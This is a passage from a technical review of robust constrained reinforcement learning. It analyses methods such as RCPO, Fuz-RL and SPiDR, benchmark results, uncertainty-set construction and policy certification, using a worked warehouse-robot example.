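|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 491 | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 542 | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 579 | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 635 | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |

Making only the return robust hardly reduced the overshoot, so the constraint needed its own worst case. Using both worst cases nearly halved the overshoot and raised the return. The penalised score doesn't separate these two improvements; with DMPO, return accounted for 154 of the 242 points gained. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a fifth variant, only with D4PG, that averaged over the simulators instead of taking the worst. It scored 601 but did worse under large changes.

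Even the best variant had an average overshoot of 0.10, which is large because the whole budget was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. However, 39 of the 55 test settings in the paper's list lay outside the training range, including all those for torso and shin length. The walker trained with torsos of 0.30 to 0.34 and was tested with torsos of 0.42 to 0.57. No RCMDP guarantee covers such changes, and the averages don't separate out the policies' performance inside the range. With altered thighs, by contrast, the robust policies kept their costs far below the budget, which suggests that they were too cautious.

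### Limiting the damage of each update

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, wanted guarantees during training and not just at the end. Their algorithm, RCPO (Robust Constrained Policy Optimization), trains its adversary by gradient descent on the parameters of a transition model. Each update then has two steps:

1. Under the worst model for the reward, RCPO looks for the most promising policy within a KL distance $\delta$ of the current one.
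2. Under the worst model for the utility, it moves to the nearest policy whose predicted utility meets the threshold.

The second step avoids a problem with older methods, which search for a feasible policy near the current one and may find none if the current policy violates the constraint.

If the current policy is feasible, Sun and colleagues prove that the next one satisfies

$$\underline V_0(\pi_{k+1})\ \ge\ \underline V_0(\pi_k)-\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(2L+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},\qquad L=\frac{\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

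$M$ is the largest ratio between the current policy's visit frequencies for the same state under two models in the set, $\epsilon_r$ measures how much the new policy's actions change the reward, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The last term is subtracted, so the theorem only limits how much worse the policy can get, although the paper calls it a bound on reward improvement. A similar bound on the new policy's constraint violation includes the adversary's error.

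Even with two actions and the smallest possible $M$, which is 1, the bound at $\gamma=0.9$ allows the reward to fall by 10, its whole range, for a step of $\delta=0.000025$. Keeping the possible drop below 0.1 requires a $\delta$ of about $2.5\times10^{-9}$. Drops can also add up over many updates. With continuous actions, $|A|$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, although the paper presents its method as suitable for large problems. Continuous states alone don't make the bound infinite.

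RCPO met its constraints on three small tasks: a gambling game, a chain of states and a frozen lake. A non-robust method violated the constraint on two of them. The larger test was Point Gather, where a simulated vehicle collects objects under a safety constraint. Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the environment after training and found that RCPO met its constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust methods. They did not compare it with another robust method, and they tested only one kind of noise, which is far from a worst case. The printed update for neural networks has the sign for a cost constraint, although the paper defines a utility, so anyone who implements it should check the sign.

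### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman's RAMU (Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty) gives worse next states more weight, whereas taking the worst one ignores all the others. Suppose three possible next states have values of 10, 8 and 2. Their plain average is 6.7 and their minimum is 2, but weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 5.4. Risk measures like RAMU's have an equivalent worst-case form, in which an adversary picks from a limited set of probability distributions over the next states. This makes them a milder version of robust planning, and the weights determine the size of that set.

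*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn the weights. The method adds noise to the next state at ten increasing levels and computes the critic's value at each. It combines these values with a fuzzy measure, which assigns a weight to every group of levels. Unlike probabilities, the weights of two disjoint groups need not add up to the weight of their union. If the union weighs more than the sum, the combined value is pessimistic in the same way as RAMU's.

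How pessimistic it is depends on a parameter $\theta$, which the method finds by solving

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+\theta g_k)=1+\theta,$$

where $g_k$ is the weight of level $k$. Positive values of $\theta$ give pessimism, and $\theta=0$ gives an ordinary weighted average. According to the paper, the network's last layer is a softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. The only solution above −1 is then $\theta=0$. (The method also keeps each weight slightly away from 0 and 1, which barely changes this.) So the method as described averages over noise levels, much like the averaging variant in the DeepMind experiments. It trains the weights to predict observed returns, which gives them no reason to favour bad outcomes.

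Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to an RCMDP, but they assume that the fuzzy measure covers the worst model for the reward and the worst model for the cost. With $\theta=0$ the measure covers only one distribution, so the assumption can hold only if the same model is worst for both. The theorem also cannot make an RCMDP easier to solve, because if the two problems are equivalent, any duality gap in one is also present in the other, and the method solves its version with a multiplier.

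The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three constrained algorithms and tested them on a cart-pole and a quadrotor, using ten random seeds with ten episodes each. The table shows the average return and the share of constraint violations under altered dynamics for one of these algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With Fuz-RL | RAMU |
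|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilise | 87, 27% | 93, 22% | 86, 20% |
| Cart-pole, follow a path | 91, 21% | 112, 22% | 79, 14% |
| Quadrotor, stabilise | 142, 28% | 156, 13% | 120, 17% |
| Quadrotor, follow a path | 203, 58% | 194, 38% | 123, 31% |

Across all three algorithms, Fuz-RL achieved higher return than RAMU in ten of twelve comparisons under altered dynamics, but had fewer violations in only four, with one tie. Fuz-RL's safety advantage came mainly from some tests with noisy observations or disturbed actions. RAMU was therefore often safer under the kind of uncertainty an RCMDP models. Neither method came close to eliminating violations.

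Training with 5 to 15 noise levels worked best. A single level left the risk high, and 25 made training harder. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly to high-dimensional states.

### A penalty in place of an adversary

The actor-critic version of RNPG replaces the adversary with a formula. Ganguly and colleagues write the value of a state as a weighted sum of features, $V(s)=\psi(s)\cdot w$, where the first feature is always 1. They measure the distance between two transition models by how much the models can disagree about the averages of these features. Within a radius $\rho$ of the nominal next-state distribution $\hat p$, the highest expected cost to come is then

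$$\max_{p}\ p\cdot V=\hat p\cdot V+\rho\,\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert_2,$$

where $w_{2:d}$ leaves out the first weight. The algorithm needs samples only from the nominal simulator.

The penalty is the same for every state and action, so in a task that never ends it raises the estimated cost equally everywhere and doesn't change which action looks best. It acts as a safety margin that makes the algorithm spend more updates on the constraint. The margin is larger when future cost varies strongly between states, as it should be, but the penalty doesn't steer the policy away from the states where the simulator is unreliable. For neural networks, Ganguly and colleagues penalise nearly all the weights, so the link to a specific uncertainty set is only an analogy.

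Ganguly and colleagues tested this version on Cartpole, a standard pole-balancing task. It was the only method to meet the constraint at test time, and it earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO. It also performed better than EpiRC-PGS and trained faster. These results are encouraging for a method that needs little compute, but Cartpole has only four state variables. They leave a convergence guarantee for this version to future work.

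### SPiDR and tests on physical robots

Robotics engineers usually prepare for model error with domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulators with random friction, masses and delays to maximise its average performance. An average constraint is weaker than a worst-case one. If the warehouse robot trained on floors with collision probabilities spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.25, it would learn to take half its corners fast, as in the ordinary CMDP, and would violate its constraint on the slipperier half of the floors.

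As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep this training method but add a penalty to the cost. Their starting point is a bound on the cost in the real system:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\mathbb E_{s,a}\big[D(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random simulator, and $L_C$ bounds how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A policy that is safe in simulation can therefore be unsafe in reality if it spends time where the simulator's predictions are poor.

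Measuring that distance requires data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from how much simulators disagree. At each step, it sends the current state and action to several random simulators and sums the variances of their predicted next states. It then adds a constant times this sum to the step's cost. The rest of the training stays the same, so engineers can use an ordinary CMDP algorithm.

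As and colleagues prove that a solution of the penalised problem meets the constraint in the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the true model error requires. This condition is hard to meet. If every simulator leaves out the same cable or loose joint, their predictions match and the penalty is close to zero where it should be large. Variance also shrinks with the square of the difference between predictions, while the distance in the bound shrinks in proportion to it, so a constant that is large enough for big errors may be too small for little ones. Randomness within the simulators, however, adds to the variance even if their probabilities are the same, which makes the policy more cautious. The theorem doesn't limit the reward lost to this caution.

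As and colleagues tested SPiDR on several simulated benchmarks and on two physical robots. They report that the policies met their constraints on both robots without any training on the real system, and that SPiDR consistently matched or beat ordinary domain randomisation. The robot tests are better evidence than another simulated perturbation because nobody chose the mismatch between the simulator and the robots by hand. But each robot is a single system in a particular condition, so these tests are limited evidence for a claim about a whole uncertainty set.

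### What the RobustRLlib benchmark measures

These papers are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks and disturbances. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones in one library and tested them under 273 kinds of disturbance. Only two of the algorithms, RAMU and SPiDR, handle constraints as well as reward, and they appear in only two tasks, both simulated: walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid and opening a drawer with a Franka arm. Both tasks use PPO-based versions of the two algorithms, although Queeney and Benosman designed RAMU for a different type of algorithm.

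In the drawer task, an episode counts as safe if the total cost of pushing joints towards their limits stays below 20. The test disturbances all lay outside the ranges used for domain randomisation. For example, the cabinet's mass varied by up to 20% in training but changed by 40% in the test. SPiDR and domain randomisation without a constraint both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. With SPiDR, 84% of episodes were safe, while none were safe with unconstrained domain randomisation.

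This shows that success at a task is a poor indicator of safety, but not that SPiDR's penalty caused the difference. The domain-randomisation policy was trained without a cost constraint, so it had no incentive to protect the joints. To isolate the penalty's effect, the experiment would have needed a policy trained with domain randomisation and an ordinary cost constraint but no penalty. The 84% figure also doesn't show whether SPiDR met an RCMDP constraint, which applies to the expected total cost rather than the share of costly episodes.

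For the walking task, Chen and colleagues define safety as staying upright for 20 seconds when commands arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest overall returns stayed upright that long in only about a quarter of episodes, and SPiDR did best under these delays. Survival is a sensible measure, but SPiDR's constraint was on a different quantity, the joint-limit cost.

The results for reward alone also matter for constrained methods. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 more under the strongest. Algorithms didn't reliably do best under the type of disturbance they were designed for. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances in two tasks, the best robust algorithms fell to less than half their normal score, a larger drop than any single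 disturbance caused. A policy that passes separate tests for friction, mass and delay may still fail when all three change together.

### What sampled tests can establish

In a small tabular problem, researchers can compute the true worst case over an uncertainty set, and Sun and colleagues report that RCPO met its worst-case constraint in the gambling game. Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a neural network in a physics simulator, so the continuous-control experiments tested policies under a limited number of conditions. A clear violation at any setting inside the set shows that a policy is not robustly feasible, but meeting the constraint at one setting doesn't show that the policy meets it at others. For example, a network's behaviour at a mass of 0.3 need not lie between its behaviour at 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging over many settings weakens the evidence further, because it can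 hide a large violation at one setting among small ones.

Few of the studies trained many policies. Mankowitz and colleagues used five random seeds per method. Chen and colleagues used three for the safety tasks, and the earlier racing-car test of mixed policies also used three. If one training run in five produced an unsafe policy, the chance of seeing no unsafe policies would be 51% with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten. An engineer who deploys a single policy needs to test that policy, since good average results for the algorithm don't rule out a bad run.

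In these experiments, policies trained with some allowance for model error usually violated their constraints less under moderate changes than policies trained on the nominal simulator alone, and they often earned as much reward or more. This held for very different substitutes for the worst case, including simple averages over noise, so the improvement is hard to credit to any particular robust formulation. The tests also give no upper bound on achievable reward against which to judge how far the policies are from optimal.

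## What does a worst-case constraint guarantee promise in deployment?

Under its robust policy, the warehouse robot takes 40% of corners fast. The policy's expected utility is at least the threshold of 4.26 on every floor with a collision probability between 0.15 and 0.25. An RCMDP offers this kind of guarantee, which leaves much uncertain about what the robot will do on a given day.

### Averages and single runs

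On the most slippery floor in the set, the robot collides at one corner in ten, and its expected utility equals the threshold. But a collision at any of the first four corners brings that run's total below the threshold, and this happens in 34% of runs.

Discounting also gives late failures little weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, everything after step 50 accounts for about 0.5% of the largest possible total. A machine that works for 50 steps and then breaks down for good scores almost as well as one that never fails, so an owner who cares about a whole shift needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

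A bound on the expected total cost also puts a weak limit on single runs. If costs are never negative and their expected total is at most $B$ under every model in the set, then the probability that a run's total reaches $5B$ is at most one in five. Engineers can get a more useful limit by defining the cost differently. Suppose a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a failure state, with no other costs and no discounting. The expected total is then the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1% under every model in the set.

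Chance constraints also involve a probability, but it may not be a probability over runs. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, assume that the transition model is known and the rewards are uncertain. They look for the highest level $y$ that a policy's expected discounted reward, scaled by $1-\gamma$, reaches with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This must hold for every reward distribution in a given family. If the family contains all distributions with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the condition becomes

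$$\mu\cdot d-\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\ \big\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}d\big\rVert_2\ \ge\ y,$$

where $d$ is the occupancy measure. The second term is a safety margin. For $\epsilon=0.05$ its factor is 4.4, compared with 1.6 if the rewards are known to be normally distributed. The 95% here describes ignorance about the rewards. Once the rewards are fixed, the constraint is still about an average over runs, just as in an RCMDP. The method also depends on knowing the transitions. Nguyen and colleagues credit Delage and Mannor with showing that chance constraints become intractable when the transition probabilities are random instead.

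### Is the real system in the set?

The guarantee holds only if the real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. Just outside the set, any violation of the constraint grows gradually. For example, on a floor with a collision probability of 0.26, the robot misses its threshold by 0.02. But the size of the violation has no such limit when the model leaves out an event, such as a person stepping into the aisle.

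To justify the radius of the uncertainty set statistically, engineers need data from the real system, because the radius has to cover the difference between the simulator and reality. More simulator data can't replace it. In Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, for example, drawing more samples from the simulator only locates the centre of the set more precisely.

### Building a set from data

Suppose an engineer has recorded $n$ transitions of the real system for each state-action pair. A standard construction, which Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe, centres each set on the observed frequencies $\hat p$ and includes every distribution $p$ with

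$$\lVert p-\hat p\rVert_1\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

The left-hand side is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The radius comes from an inequality by Weissman and colleagues. The factor $|S||A|$ makes the bound hold for all state-action pairs at once, and $2^{|S|}$ is the number of sets of next states whose combined frequency could differ from its true probability. The resulting sa-rectangular set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$.

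With 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the L1 radius of each uncertainty set is about 0.165, or 0.083 in total variation. This takes 40,000 recorded transitions spread evenly over the pairs, and real logs are rarely so even. If a pair has no data, its uncertainty set has to contain every possible next-state distribution, as in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025).

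The remaining 5% is the chance that a dataset produces an uncertainty set that excludes the true model, not a failure rate per run or per robot. If the set does exclude the true model, the guarantee covers none of the robots that run the policy.

### From the radius to the return

For rewards or costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.083 can change a policy's return by at most 7.4, where the maximum return is 10. This follows from the standard bound in the discussion of RRPO, $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\rho$ is the total variation radius.

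Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound overstates how errors build up. It adds another share $\rho$ of misdirected probability at every step, which comes to more than 100% after 13 steps. In fact, at least $(1-\rho)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps. With known rewards, this leads to the bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

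| Samples per pair | Total variation radius | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

No better bound is possible without more information about the problem. Lobel and Parr prove this with a system that earns a reward of 1 at every step under one model. Under the other model, the system has probability $\rho$ at each step of entering a state that earns nothing forever.

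Most systems lose less than the standard bound allows, and exact robust evaluation accounts for this. Moving a share $\rho$ of probability lowers the expected value of the next state by at most $\rho$ times the difference between the best and worst state values. The total loss is therefore at most $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ times this difference. The standard bound assumes the largest possible difference, which is 10 here. If the state values differ by at most 1, the loss with 1,000 samples is at most 0.74 instead of 7.4.

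The robot is such a case. A clear aisle is worth exactly one unit of utility more than a collision, because both lead to the next corner. With three states, two actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the total variation radius is 0.059. The standard bound allows the utility of always driving slowly to fall by as much as 5.3, more than its full value of 4.74, but the exact worst-case fall over the same uncertainty set is 0.39.

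### The price of a large set

Even with exact evaluation, a large set restricts how often the robot may take corners fast. Suppose the recorded frequencies match the simulator, with a collision rate of 0.2. The table shows how many corners the robot may take fast under two kinds of 95% set. The general set allows errors in every transition. The structured set assumes that the collision probability is the only unknown and uses an exact confidence interval for it.

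| Samples per pair | General set | Only the collision probability unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | infeasible | 42% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 46% | 49% |

With perfect knowledge, the figure would be 50%. With fewer than about 680 samples, no policy is feasible under the general set. Even always driving slowly fails, because the set includes models in which slow driving causes collisions. An infeasible RCMDP may therefore mean that the engineer has too little data, not that the task is unsafe.

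The two-state example from Ma and colleagues shows the same pattern. If a move is known to succeed with probability 0.5, the best reward is 1.889. The best reward falls to 1.838 if that probability may be off by up to 0.1, to 1.700 for 0.25, and to 1.500 for 0.35. If the probability may be off by more than 0.382, no policy meets the threshold.

### Choosing smaller sets

The structured column of the table depends on knowing which transitions are uncertain. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use this kind of knowledge systematically. In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through depends in a known way on the rover's position, and also on the channels' reliabilities, which are unknown but the same everywhere. Data from one position therefore narrows down the probabilities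 at all the others.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared uncertainty sets built from the same 100,000 simulated trajectories at 99.9% confidence. With a separate interval for each distinct transition probability, the best policy's chance of success could only be bounded between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared reliabilities narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515. Shared parameters link different states, so the exact set is not rectangular. The researchers enclose it in a slightly larger rectangular set, which keeps the guarantee valid and makes the worst case computable.

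Their method can also detect a wrong model, which is not possible when the intervals are used separately. Sometimes no parameter values fit all the intervals, so the set is empty. If the assumed structure is right, this happens with probability at most 0.1%, so an empty set is strong evidence against the structure.

Petrik and Russell reduce the set differently. They argue that a confidence region is larger than necessary because it protects every policy and every list of state values at once, while the engineer will deploy only one policy. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts from a Bayesian model of the transitions and fits the set to the state values that come up while it solves the problem. In a one-step test at 95% confidence, which allows a 5% error rate, the return estimates from confidence regions never exceeded the true return, while those from RSVF did about 5% of the time. In two complete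 MDPs, however, RSVF made no errors either, so it was still too cautious there.

In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) take a low percentile of the next state's expected value under the Bayesian model at each state-action pair, without constructing an explicit uncertainty set. In a one-step example with two good outcomes and a rare bad one, the usual Bayesian region guarantees a reward of 0.025, while the percentile is about 0.15 (the paper prints 0.17). The difference grows with the number of states. By their asymptotic formula at the 95% level, the Bayesian region is at least 2.5 times too wide in some direction with 10 states, and at least 6.7 times with 100.

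On an inventory problem, they measured the return that each policy exceeded under 95% of the test models. Their method scored 458, a Bayesian L1 region scored 370, and a policy from a set like the one in the worked example scored 0. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) shows that a set's shape matters as well as its size, because only its width in directions that change the return does harm. Reshaping the L1 region with weights raised its score from 370 to 454.

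None of these experiments had constraints, and constraints make the smaller sets harder to use. A single confidence region covers the reward and every utility, but a percentile depends on the values it is applied to, so each utility needs its own calculation and its own share of the permitted error. Lobo and colleagues also divide the error among the states, which is enough for a policy that picks one action in each state. Constrained policies often randomise, and then the error generally has to be divided among all state-action pairs.

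### Stricter thresholds and safety margins

Raising the threshold from $b$ to $b+\varepsilon$, as Kitamura and colleagues suggest, removes a permitted violation of $\varepsilon$ only if some policy can meet the stricter threshold under every model. In the two-state example, the threshold can rise from $1/9$ to at most $2/9$.

A larger increase in the threshold could replace the uncertainty set. The engineer would solve the ordinary CMDP for the nominal model with a threshold of $b+\Delta$. This problem is a linear program with no duality gap. If $\Delta$ is at least as large as the possible change in utility, the resulting policy meets the original threshold under every model in the set. With the worked figures, however, a general bound requires a margin of 4.3 on a scale of 10, which is too large for most problems.

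Much smaller margins are enough if they only have to cover sampling error in one estimated model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a margin of $\varepsilon\zeta/32$ for long-run averages, where $\zeta$ is the slack in Slater's condition. In a CMDP with rewards between 0 and 1, raising the threshold by $\Delta$ lowers the best average reward by at most $\Delta/\zeta$, so this margin lowers it by at most $\varepsilon/32$. The number of samples grows as $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$, so halving the slack quadruples the data needed. The bound on lost reward depends on the best reward being a concave function of the threshold, which may not be true with an uncertainty set.

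Engineers can also find the margin by trial. They solve the nominal CMDP, compute the policy's worst-case utility, and raise the margin until that utility meets the original threshold. For the robot, a margin of 0.095 gives the robust optimum of 40%. In the two-state example with a nominal success probability of 0.5, raising the threshold from $1/9$ to $4/19$ gives $x=8/17$. The linear program then returns the best robust policy, although the robust problem has a duality gap.

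In both examples, the policy has only one number to choose. With more choices, a margin can be wasteful because the nominal model contains no information about which transitions are uncertain. Suppose the robot can take each corner fast in either of two lanes. Long experience puts the collision probability in the old lane at 0.2. The estimate for the new lane is also 0.2, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and a fast corner there gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 1. The optimal policy for the nominal CMDP uses the new lane whatever the margin, and is safe only if the robot takes at most a third of its corners fast. The robust policy uses the old lane and takes half of them fast.

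### Certifying a policy after training

Finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, but checking a given policy is easy if the uncertainty set is rectangular. The engineer solves one robust Bellman equation for each utility and compares each result with its threshold. This check works the same way whether the policy came from a Lagrangian loop with no convergence proof, a nominal CMDP with a margin, or an expert's rules.

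Petrik and Russell prove that a confidence region's guarantee covers all policies simultaneously. An engineer can therefore train a thousand policies on the recorded data, check them all against a set built from the same data, and deploy the one with the highest worst-case reward among those that pass. The 95% confidence needs no correction for the number of policies tried. RSVF's smaller sets don't allow this, because their guarantee covers only the policy that RSVF returns.

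A safe policy can fail the check if the uncertainty set is too large. A policy that passes may be far from optimal, but the Lagrangian with a shared adversary gives an upper bound on the best possible reward. In the two-state example that bound is 1.889, so a policy with a certified reward of 1.700 achieves at least 90% of the best possible.

This procedure needs a finite model with a set of transition probabilities. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, instead certify policies across a range of environments, such as a drone's flights on days with different winds. They train a policy on some of the environments and verify it on the rest. For each verification environment, they build an interval model from recorded trajectories and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. They use these bounds to derive an upper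 bound on the risk that the policy will perform below a stated level in a new environment. Discarding the worst few verification environments raises this level but also raises the risk bound.

If performance in each environment were known exactly, a policy's success in all of 100 randomly drawn environments would show with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3% of such environments. The bound is somewhat weaker when performance is estimated. The method works for policies from any source, but the policy must be fixed before the verification data are used. An engineer who tries many policies on the same data and keeps the best one loses the stated confidence. The bound applies to new environments drawn from the same distribution, whereas an RCMDP guarantee covers every model in its set, however rare.
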